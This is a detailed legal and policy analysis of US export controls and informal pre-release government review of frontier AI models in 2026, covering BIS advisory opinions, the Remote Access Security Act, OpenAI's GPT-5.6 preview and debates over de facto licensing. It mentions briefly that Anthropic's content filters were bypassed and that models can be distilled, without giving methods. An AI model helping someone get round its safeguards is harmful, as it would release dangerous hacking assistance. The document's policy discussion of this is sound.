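For years BIS had taken nearly the opposite view of cloud services. In October 2008 BIS was asked whether renting out computing power over the internet was subject to the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that this was a service and that the provider was not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality, BIS wrote. Anthropic couldn't carry out that check in June. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect information on users' citizenship.

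In 2011 BIS added that a cloud provider did not need deemed export licences for foreign administrators who maintained its systems. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) pointed out that BIS did not say what would happen if the provider released controlled technology to other foreign nationals.

The opinion that comes closest to covering a hosted model is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). It concerns customers who use a program in the cloud without downloading it. BIS concluded that no software is exported, because the foreign user sends data to a server in the United States and gets processed data back. This would also describe a chatbot, which receives a prompt and returns an answer. But BIS also wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context" and did not explain when.

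These opinions help Anthropic but don't settle the question. The 2009 opinion is a looser match than the 2014 one because customers who rent computing power bring their own programs, while Anthropic's customers pay for abilities that Anthropic built. Each opinion also addresses only one set of facts, and under the EAR, nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a ruling on whether an item is subject to the regulations. The industry has nonetheless relied on all three for years, and Mayer Brown points out that BIS still has them on its website.

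The definition of release also suggests that using a hosted model is not an export. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not one either, because it reveals nothing. A Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange of a prompt and an answer as a release of Fable 5, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

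This is true of American law, but not of export control everywhere. In the European Union, according to ICTRecht, an export may occur as soon as someone abroad receives login details for a server that holds a controlled item. BIS has also written broader rules, such as one for certain encryption software that counts making the program available for transfer to people abroad as an export, unless the provider takes precautions. BIS has no similar rule for AI models, and even the encryption rule is about copies of the program leaving the country.

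A rule on software keys, which neither Harvard Law Review nor Mayer Brown discusses, is more useful to Commerce. Since December 2024, the EAR have treated a software key like the software it unlocks, so exporting the key requires a licence if exporting the software does. Commerce could argue that a customer's login for Fable 5 is such a key, and that it needs a licence because the letter imposed a licence requirement on the underlying software. But the rule seems to be meant for customers who already have the program and need a key to activate it or renew a subscription. If it covered every login to every hosted program, BIS would have reversed its 2014 opinion without mentioning it.

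### Distillation and dangerous answers

Commerce has two better replies, and both are about what a user can take away from a model.

Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to release because a determined user can rebuild much of the model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic would have difficulty denying this risk, since it has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' abilities in this way.

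Harvard Law Review responds to the distillation argument by comparing a model's answers to object code. Engineers can sometimes work back from object code to source code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release of source code, it is hard to see why distillation should make an answer a release of the model. The comparison works well for users inside the United States but is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. Distillation also takes a massive number of questions, so it would justify controls on bulk users more easily than a ban on people who ask only a few.

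Rozenshtein's argument applies whether or not users receive the model. If technology is information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, some of a model's answers may be technology. An answer that explains how to build a controlled hacking tool would be technology, and showing it to a user plainly reveals it. This would also make sense of BIS's 2014 remark that technology might be exported even where software was not.

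The argument is persuasive for some of a model's answers, but the June 12 directive covered all of them. Lutnick did not mention outputs or name the controlled items they might help someone build. Harvard Law Review adds that an answer nobody has requested yet is at most potential access. Many answers would also fall outside the EAR because they repeat published information.

Rozenshtein recognises that the ban covers all access to the model, although only some of its answers are dangerous. He thinks Commerce would have to defend the complete ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers. The strength of that argument depends on the dispute over Amazon's findings. If the bypass produced nothing beyond what other public models would provide, as Anthropic maintained, the case for a precaution covering every user is weak. If it was an early sign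 that the filters could fail more seriously, the case is stronger, though Commerce would still be requiring a licence for millions of harmless exchanges to stop a few dangerous ones.

### Four cases

Commerce has its strongest case when a foreign employee can handle the weights. Suppose an Anthropic researcher from India, in San Francisco on a work visa, can open and copy the weights of Mythos 5. If weights are technology, showing them to the researcher is a release, which the law treats as an export to India. Anthropic could still argue that weights are closer to object code, although BIS put them in a technology category when it wrote its control on weights in January 2025. A colleague from India who uses the model only through an internal chat window is in much the same position as a customer.

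When a developer in Canada sends prompts to a model hosted in the United States, the deemed-export rule and its exclusion of object code are irrelevant, because the developer is not in the United States. The question is whether anything controlled leaves the United States. The weights do not, and under the 2014 opinion neither does the software. The model's answer does, so Commerce would have to show that it contained controlled technology. Commerce would also need the theory of diversion, since Canada is not among the countries in section 744.22. Legion Legaltech, the company that sued over the directive, has employees in this position. If Anthropic instead copied the weights to a data centre in Toronto, that would plainly be an export.

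Of the four cases, the government's position is weakest when **a foreign resident of the United States uses a chatbot**. A resident with a green card does not count as a foreign person, so there is no export. If the resident is a French student on a visa, Commerce can rely only on the deemed-export rule, because nothing leaves the country. It then has to show that the chatbot released technology or source code to the student, and an ordinary conversation reveals neither. Harvard Law Review concludes that without such a release, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreign nationals inside the United States.

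Some developers post a model's weights online for anyone to copy, so a person in Beijing can download the whole model. The EAR do not apply if the developer has put no restrictions on sharing the weights further, because the weights then count as published. Reddie notes that export restrictions have so far not covered open-weight models, since nobody can contain them once they are released.

So under the government's reading, a company may publish a model's weights for anyone to download without a licence, but may need a licence to let someone in Canada use the model on its servers. BIS has already narrowed the exclusion for published material to restrict encryption software and computer files for making guns, and it could try to do the same for weights.

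### Other powers the government might have used

The president could have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions. It covers dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, so the government would not need to show that a service is an export. The Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud-based services to Russia. But Harvard Law Review finds IEEPA a poor fit in other ways. The existing emergency order on information technology targets imports and foreign adversaries, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

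IEEPA also bars the president from restricting "informational materials", to protect the free exchange of ideas. ECRA forbids Commerce to control anything that this part of IEEPA protects, and section 4817 repeats the prohibition for emerging technology. Harvard Law Review therefore appears to be mistaken when it describes the protection as a limit that the EAR lack. Legion has argued in its complaint that the directive restricts informational materials. It is unsettled whether a model or its answers qualify, but Commerce would face that question under either statute.

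BIS could instead have put the models on its control list. Mayer Brown suggests the 0Y521 series, a category for temporarily controlling items while officials decide on a permanent classification. A published entry with technical thresholds would apply to every developer, and each would know in advance what worried the government. It could also confirm a narrower reading, which Mayer Brown considers possible, that BIS was concerned with the offensive abilities of these two models and was not claiming authority over AI models in general.

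However, a list entry that made a model a controlled item would not settle whether using the hosted model counts as an export. The January 2025 entry for model weights, which is still in the EAR though BIS does not enforce it, also covers the weights and not their use.

The existing power to control the activities of US persons best fits a service. ECRA directs the president to control what Americans do to support foreign military intelligence services, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented this in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. These controls apply even when the items are not subject to the EAR. BIS had warned in its 2009 opinion that a provider whose cloud service was outside the EAR could still break the law if it knew it was helping a customer build missiles or chemical weapons. Knowledge here includes being aware that this is highly probable.

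Commerce could have used this approach to bar Anthropic from serving the GRU without claiming that a chatbot's answer is an export. It would also have fit the military-intelligence rule Lutnick cited. It would not have removed Fable 5 from the market, because Anthropic had no reason to think nearly all its foreign users worked for military intelligence.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would give Commerce the power it claimed in June. The *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to ECRA as a category Commerce can control, separate from exports. It would cover a foreign person who uses the internet or a cloud service to access a controlled item from a different location than the item itself. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign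 policy.

This would remove most of the argument over whether using a hosted model counts as a release. The developer in Canada and the French student would both be covered, as long as the servers were somewhere else. Foreign users would need a licence whenever BIS chose to require one (Bloomberg Government, *BGOV Bill Analysis*, 2026). The bill also extends BIS's power to inform individual companies that they need a licence, so BIS could restrict access to a model with a letter like the one to Anthropic. The bill does not amend section 4817, whose interim controls would still apply only to exports, reexports and transfers, and it would not give Commerce power over Americans who use a model in the United States.

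Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that current law does not cover remote access. The House passed it five months before the directive, so its members were not reacting to Anthropic's case. But legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have, and a vote in one chamber does not change what Congress enacted in 2018.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby News, *Remote Access Security Act*). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August (PolicySoup, *Remote Access Security Act*). The committee has also had a Senate version from David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, since December 2025 (WTFVote, *Remote Access Security Act*).

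The House bill would require Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations on remote access, including the risk they address and their likely effect on the economy. The committees could not veto the regulations. The requirement applies to regulations, so a letter to a single company would apparently not trigger it.

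## When a voluntary review works as a licence

Congress has yet to decide whether Commerce may require a licence for the use of a hosted model. Since withdrawing the June 12 directive, the government has mostly relied on requests. Whether a request works as a licence depends on what would happen to a developer that refused. A practical test is whether the developer could launch without approval and withstand the consequences.

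Suppose a city asks its restaurants to close at ten. If a restaurant can stay open until midnight and lose nothing, the city has only made a request. But if the city has just shut one restaurant for weeks, and the others believe it would do it again, they will close at ten even if the city calls the rule voluntary.

Whether a voluntary review works as a licence is a matter of degree, since a fine that would ruin a small company would hardly matter to OpenAI. It depends on the penalties a developer can reasonably expect, so a review can work as a licence even if officials never punish anyone. The developer's motive does not matter, because a company that would happily have waited for approval is still under a de facto licence if it could not have gone ahead without it.

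### OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June 2026. Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to start with a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

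Both offices advise the president and neither regulates companies, but the Commerce Department was also involved. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose letter had taken Anthropic's models off the market 12 days earlier. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The source also said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and denied that the administration was becoming more heavy-handed in general.

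Altman told his staff about the limited preview that Wednesday. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to the technology news site The Information. He thought cooperating was the best way to get to a wide launch, which he hoped would follow a couple of weeks later.

The preview opened on Friday 26 June to 20 partners, a figure Quartz attributed to Bloomberg. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman said that it was "bad news" and that the model was arriving "in limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on". The company was unhappy but believed the approval process was temporary, according to a person familiar with its thinking cited in WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

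OpenAI used milder words in its official announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent a list. Altman's memo is probably more accurate, because he was explaining the delay to his own employees and had less reason to be tactful about officials. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* also describes the organisations as government-approved.

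In the announcement, OpenAI also gave its own reasons for caution. In its tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the level of hacking ability at which its internal rules call for stronger safeguards. But it added that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, and that this uncertainty was part of the reason for a phased launch. Judging by Altman's post, though, OpenAI probably would not have held the model back without the request.

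Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, tested the model further during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI announced a public launch that night, and the model became generally available on 9 July, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). That was 13 days after the preview began.

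A White House official disputed the account of a green light, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of launches "rest entirely with the companies". But OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leadership (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). Altman told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during the talks, but did not say what they were. He thought government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next launch to go more smoothly.

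No rule required OpenAI to wait, so the official may have been right about the law. But OpenAI waited, and it launched publicly within two days of getting an answer it understood as approval.

### The unpublished framework

While GPT-5.6 was in preview, officials and companies were negotiating a more regular procedure. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the procedure would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could get new models at home and abroad. The administration finished the framework by the executive order's deadline of 1 August, but refused to disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the procedure (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

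On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Much of what the public knows about it comes from anonymous sources briefed on those meetings, who may have remembered or understood the text differently.

According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered frontier model is a closed-source model (one whose weights the developer does not release) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' sources said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. In Ramkumar (2026), *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, the Wall Street Journal's sources described the threshold a little more specifically, as state-of-the-art ability in cybersecurity and hacking, based on performance benchmarks.

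Both accounts can be true. The benchmarking process is classified under the executive order, so executives may have heard only a general description of it. The order also allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn its own result without learning how the NSA reached it.

Axios reported several other terms:

- Employees' access to a model would be limited during the review of up to 30 days.
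- The model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it.
- Officials from various parts of the administration would take part, rather than a single office.
- Officials encouraged companies to hand over models close to their public launch instead of early versions.

The cost of taking part depends on how finished the model is when officials test it. Testers learn more from a nearly finished model because its safeguards are in place. But a developer can keep working on an early version during testing, whereas it earns nothing from a finished model that is waiting for release. A 30-day review near the end of development may therefore delay release by close to 30 days, not counting any period in which only trusted partners have the model.

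The framework probably applies mainly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ramkumar's sources expected those companies' most powerful tools to bring them into it, but thought Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part. Some in the industry worried that companies the White House did not invite on 4 August would not opt in because they knew too little about the review, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). This lack of information hardly matters for a developer well below the threshold, but one close to it has no published standard to measure itself against.

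### Choosing the trusted partners

Trusted partners can use a model to repair their systems before attackers get anything similar, and they also get a commercial head start. Under the executive order, developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select" these partners, wording that would allow anything from consultation to a government veto.

By July the arrangement was reportedly close to a veto. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government would have to explicitly approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). One of them said that the White House would control access through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws it launched that week. This would expand the clearinghouse's role under the executive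 order, which is to find flaws and coordinate repairs. The order deals with the choice of partners separately.

A White House official replied that participation is voluntary and that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases." CNBC's sources were talking about partner lists, not releases, so both accounts may be true.

No list of partners under the framework has been published, but two lists that officials drew up before it existed give some idea of the numbers. About 20 organisations had access to the GPT-5.6 preview, and Lutnick's letter of the same day allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. Axios found it unclear who would qualify under the framework, or whether any foreign government could. The programme was still poorly understood in September, when The Information ran a report headlined *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*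 and described membership as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America.

With no criteria to meet, companies have good reason to court officials. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Just Security, 2026) reports that the law firm A&O Shearman advised clients to engage "proactively" with agencies to improve their chances of selection. Critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) warned that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who, before an election, gives early access to the Republican National Committee and denies it to the Democratic National Committee. Nothing in the order's text would rule this out.

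Just Security also says a developer and the government might restrict a covered model to the partners indefinitely. The order would allow this, but the developer would have to agree to give up its largest market, the public. GPT-5.6 had its full launch in under two weeks.

### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are public, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Wall Street Journal described this as an exemption for US companies, such as Nvidia. Officials also told American companies at the 4 August meeting that Chinese open-weight models would not be tested, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

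The executive order defines a covered frontier model by a test of hacking ability and doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. An open-weight model could pass that test as easily as a closed one, so officials chose the exemption themselves when they wrote the framework.

A voluntary review depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", as a source told Axios, and Chinese developers have little reason to care about that. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that the framework is for cooperation before models launch, and that restricting Chinese models is a separate dispute over access and government purchasing. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said that the administration wants to support American open-source AI.

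The exemption for open-weight models is odd if the aim is to reduce risk, however, because developers cannot switch off published weights as they can a hosted model. If testing before launch is worthwhile, a highly capable open-weight model needs it more than a closed one does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic would gain commercially from such a rule because it sells closed models that compete with free ones, but this does not make the safety argument wrong.

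The exemption also affects whether the review works as a licence. Formally, any developer can launch without review by publishing the model's weights. But OpenAI or Anthropic could hardly afford to do so, because it would mean permanently giving the product away to competitors as well as customers. The exemption therefore frees companies that already wanted to publish their weights and does little for the rest.

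### The autumn launches and the White House Accord

Altman said in early September that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, had gone through a government review, which he called a "productive process" in an interview reported in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI launched Astra to Daybreak customers on 3 September and planned to add a select group of others before making it broadly available, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

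This resembles the executive order's sequence of government first, then partners, then everyone, but OpenAI had its own reason to go slowly. In its safety documentation, OpenAI (2026) described Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of hacking ability, above the level it had assigned to GPT-5.6. A careful developer might have staged that launch even if officials hadn't asked. Altman sounded much happier than in June, perhaps because the procedure had improved or because OpenAI had planned for the review.

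Other launches this autumn are much harder to judge. CBS News reported on 10 September that neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. If neither says anything about a model, its developer may have skipped the review, the model may have fallen below the threshold, or it may have passed without incident. Conner noted that by October it was still unclear even who had access to the framework.

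On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a further set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general). On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

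The accord applies to companies that the framework may not cover. Meta and SpaceX might not have covered models, and Nvidia's open-weight models are exempt. An auditor examines how a company runs itself and does not decide who may use a model, so the accord alone does not control access. It could help control access if officials began to treat a bad audit as a reason to delay a launch or send another letter.

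### The argument that this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, on the left, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute have both criticised the arrangement as de facto licensing. Thierer told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Their argument depends on three premises.

One condition is that officials ask developers to hold a model back until the government has tested it. This is well established for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI confirmed the request and the White House disputed only what to call the outcome. The evidence for later models is the executive order, the reported terms of the framework, and Astra.

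Another premise is that officials give an answer and the launch depends on it. OpenAI's talk of a green light and the timing of the launch support this, but the White House denies it, and the order provides for no such answer. Officials could in theory give the company their findings and let it decide whether to launch. The GPT-5.6 talks do not seem to have worked that way, given that Lutnick reportedly wanted to see that the whole government had approved the model.

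The argument depends most on the remaining premise, that a developer could not risk going ahead without the answer. The June 12 directive is an implied threat behind every later request, and the Center for American Progress considers it certain that OpenAI took note. According to Ramkumar, industry executives said bypassing the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up afterwards. Emil Michael of the White House's AI task force made the threat fairly explicit with his remark about using export controls again.

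A company whose income depends on having one of the best models would give up a good deal to avoid an open-ended shutdown, and OpenAI could not have known in June that Anthropic's shutdown would last only 19 days. Lutnick had imposed the licence requirement "until further notice", and when the GPT-5.6 preview opened, Fable 5 was still off the market with no date for its return. Counted in days, defiance may not look much worse than waiting, since OpenAI waited 13 days for its full launch. A developer that expected those same delays would save time by waiting only if it put the chance of a letter above about two in three.

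The premise is plausible, but it is untested because no developer is publicly known to have launched a covered model against the government's wishes. If one did and faced no consequences, there would be little reason to call the review a licence.

The White House's main objection to calling the review a licence is that section 3(c) of the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. This settles what section 3 authorises, but a de facto licence is by definition one that no law formally requires. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have made the review mandatory without a statute, so it gave up little by including the disclaimer. A reluctant developer can cite the disclaimer, but the government would still have its export powers.

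A better objection is that OpenAI consented. Fortune (2026) reported that the company described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. It had also been working with officials on the launch since before the June 12 directive, so fear of a similar directive cannot explain all of its cooperation. By early May, all five leading American laboratories had agreed to testing before launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. That was before the directive but a day after reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review.

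Those agreements gave officials access to models but no say over when a model would launch or who its customers would be. OpenAI probably agreed to testing willingly but accepted the delay more grudgingly, judging by Altman's "bad news" remark and the company's statement that such a process should not become the long-term default.

No refusal of a launch is publicly known. An office that approves every application is still licensing them, but the lack of known refusals suggests that the review has so far delayed and altered launches more than it has stopped them. The record may be incomplete, because a developer that dropped or postponed a model after a discouraging review would not have to tell anyone and might prefer not to.

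Leading developers have themselves asked for government review. According to Just Security, an OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations and did not think any laboratory should make such decisions alone. This makes it less likely that the industry was forced into a system it hates. It is weaker evidence that the review is not a licence, since established companies often welcome licensing that keeps newcomers out. OpenAI had also asked for a repeatable process, but in June it received a request about one model before the rules had been written.

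On this evidence, GPT-5.6 was under a de facto licence from late June until 7 July, because releasing it to the public without approval would probably have exposed OpenAI to consequences it was unwilling to risk. The most capable closed models have probably been under a similar licence since August. This is less certain because Astra's review is the only one with much of a public account, and OpenAI did not complain about it. The review does not work as a licence for open-weight developers or companies below the threshold.

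### Persuasion and coercion

Under the First Amendment, US officials may try to persuade a company to stop distributing someone's speech, but they may not coerce the company into doing so. Whether a developer can do without approval is a separate question, so a voluntary review could be a de facto licence without being unlawful coercion.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that Rhode Island was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship. A state commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done about the lists. The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, but a distributor stopped selling the listed titles.

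In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers and banks to stop doing business with it. According to the NRA, Vullo told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it did less business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim go forward, taking the NRA's allegations as true at that stage. It looked at the regulator's wording and tone, her authority over the companies, whether they perceived a threat, and whether she had mentioned any adverse consequences.

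For GPT-5.6, those considerations support different conclusions. The reported wording was mild, because the two White House offices "asked" and nobody has described an explicit threat to OpenAI. The offices had no regulatory power over the company, but the Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books either, and Lutnick's department had just used its export powers on a competitor. Whether OpenAI felt threatened is unclear, since it called the arrangement voluntary and Altman called the talks collaborative. No official needed to mention consequences while Anthropic's models were still down. Michael's later remark about export controls would be stronger evidence of a threat, but only in a case about a launch that came after it.

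These precedents fit poorly, mainly because both protect speech. The government often pressures companies for other reasons, such as to get a faulty car recalled, and the First Amendment doesn't restrict most of that pressure. Courts have not settled whether launching a hosted model counts as speech. Even if it does, a judge would have to consider whether officials meant to suppress speech in the model's output or to keep a hacking tool from criminals. Officials may still enforce the law under *Vullo*, so an honest warning that a model would need an export licence might be lawful if Commerce had the power to require one.

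The parties also differ. The book publishers and the NRA sued because officials had pressed other companies to drop them. In June the government pressed OpenAI about OpenAI's own product, and OpenAI has not objected. The customers who had to wait are more like the publishers, but they would have to show that officials, rather than OpenAI's own caution, caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Court rejected a suit by social media users who blamed federal officials for the platforms' moderation, because they had not shown a close enough link between the two. OpenAI's customers would face the same difficulty, and the officials' side of the conversation is mostly secret.

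## Executive discretion compared with rules set by law

OpenAI waited for approval of GPT-5.6 with no public standard for what officials needed to see. Officials have discretion to the extent that they can decide without a published threshold, a time limit, written reasons, an appeal or a duty to report. Most officials have some discretion. A building inspector, for example, has to judge whether a staircase is safe, but the building code is public and the owner can appeal.

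In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, policy consultant De Mooy (2026) accepts that a government may reasonably review powerful models before launch. De Mooy turns a similar list into a test of whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about how the review works.

### The five questions applied to 2026

De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict whether a model will be covered before it finishes training it. Nobody can do so under the executive order, because the benchmark is secret. Lutnick named two models in the June 12 directive without giving any technical criterion. A developer may at least ask the government about its own model, but Hickok (2026) notes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the engineers who built the model might not learn the answer unless they hold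 a security clearance.

The government does best on the question of how long a review can last, because the order limits its initial review to 30 days. De Mooy also wants the developer to be free to launch when the time is up, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. In theory developers already have that freedom, since the review is voluntary. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) warns that a developer who launched without the government's approval could face a legal and financial backlash. The licence requirement on Anthropic's models had no end date.

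In early August, De Mooy put the number of organisations approved for early access at roughly 100 and found no published criteria for approval. The essay calls this industrial policy without accountability, because researchers, small firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate access.

De Mooy says a developer that thinks officials are wrong should get a written explanation, a stated way to have the restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority. Anthropic had to negotiate with the department that had shut its models down. De Mooy says companies have these rights in every other regulated field, including export controls, but this overstates their rights under export controls. Lutnick gave Anthropic no hearing before the restriction and little explanation in the letter.

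De Mooy would let officials keep technical findings secret but wants them to publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. The government publishes none of this. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models. Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

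The government therefore earns partial credit on the threshold and the time limit and none on the other three questions. The leaked terms of the framework don't improve this result, because they include no access criteria, appeal process or public reporting.

### The case for discretion

Discretion may have been the right choice even if it scores low on this test. Its defenders can argue that AI moves too fast for rules, and the usual federal procedure is slow. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the US could restrict dangerous models, a significant rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment and up to 90 more days in a final review. That could take seven or eight months, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and respond to comments. If the agency also wants to collect standard information from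 ten or more companies, approval for the forms can take another 200 days. By comparison, Anthropic went from announcing its first Mythos model to launching Fable 5 in about two months.

Mark and Scher, who favour licensing, conclude from this timetable that Congress should exempt an AI regulator from most of these steps. Agencies can also skip public comment when they have good cause, so a rule can be both quick and public. The administration wrote its framework in 60 days, and publishing the unclassified parts would hardly have delayed it.

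Another worry is that developers will game a published threshold. De Mooy agrees that a limit on training computation has this problem. A developer can keep its training just under the limit, use more efficient methods to do more with the same computation, or add dangerous abilities through further training with little extra computation. A secret test of what the model can do is much harder to game. De Mooy proposes using a public number only to decide which models to test for dangerous abilities. Most developers would then know whether their models would be tested, and the test questions would stay secret.

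Some evidence has to stay secret. Hickok, who is otherwise critical of the order, explains that a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. This is a good reason to classify the test, but it doesn't explain why the government won't say how many models it has tested. For decades, export officials published technical thresholds, including those for encryption, while keeping their assessment methods secret.

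The remaining argument is that nobody can write a good rule for a danger they have never seen. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their meaning is settled. Lawmakers settle the meaning of a rule, such as "no driving above 55 miles an hour", before anyone drives, while a court works out the meaning of a standard, such as "no driving at an excessive speed", afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time it matters, because drivers have to guess what it allows and courts have to decide each case.

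A rule that costs F to write and saves s each time it applies is worth writing if it will apply more than F/s times before it goes out of date. For example, if working out a good threshold for hacking ability cost $50 million and saved developers and officials $10 million per launch, the rule would recover its cost after five launches. Developers launched six models in about three months in spring 2026, so even a short-lived rule might be worth the cost.

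On this reasoning, discretion made most sense in June, when Fable 5 was the first model of its class sold to the public, and it makes less sense as similar models follow. Fast progress weakens this conclusion somewhat, because a threshold that becomes obsolete within a few months will apply to few launches.

But Kaplow was comparing two kinds of public law. Drivers know they must not go too fast, and when a court fines one of them, it explains why, which helps the next driver. Developers got no such explanation in 2026. Kaplow's analysis therefore supports a loosely worded public standard for new dangers much more than it supports decisions that officials never explain.

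The need for speed is a similarly limited justification. Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court has let officials seize diseased food before its owner gets a hearing, and they expect courts to be at least as tolerant if an AI model poses an imminent danger. That could justify sending a letter within hours, but not failing to hold a hearing in the following weeks.

Some critics of the administration accept that the executive needs a power to restrict AI models. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power, with disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

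### The case against discretion

Favouritism is the most obvious risk. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model but lets through that of a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers have made sizable donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions. There is no public evidence that a donation has led to a faster review. A formal agency would not end the problem. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute accuses the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of ordering extra drug reviews for political reasons, even though it works under a detailed statute. But a drug company can usually see the FDA's stated reasons and contest them.

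Officials could also use their power over launches as leverage in unrelated disputes. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting Claude's use for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Trump has also issued an order against "woke AI", and the Center for American Progress says it is easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's answers before allowing its release. No such demand has become public, and Anthropic's known promises in June all concerned security. But the detailed terms are secret, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

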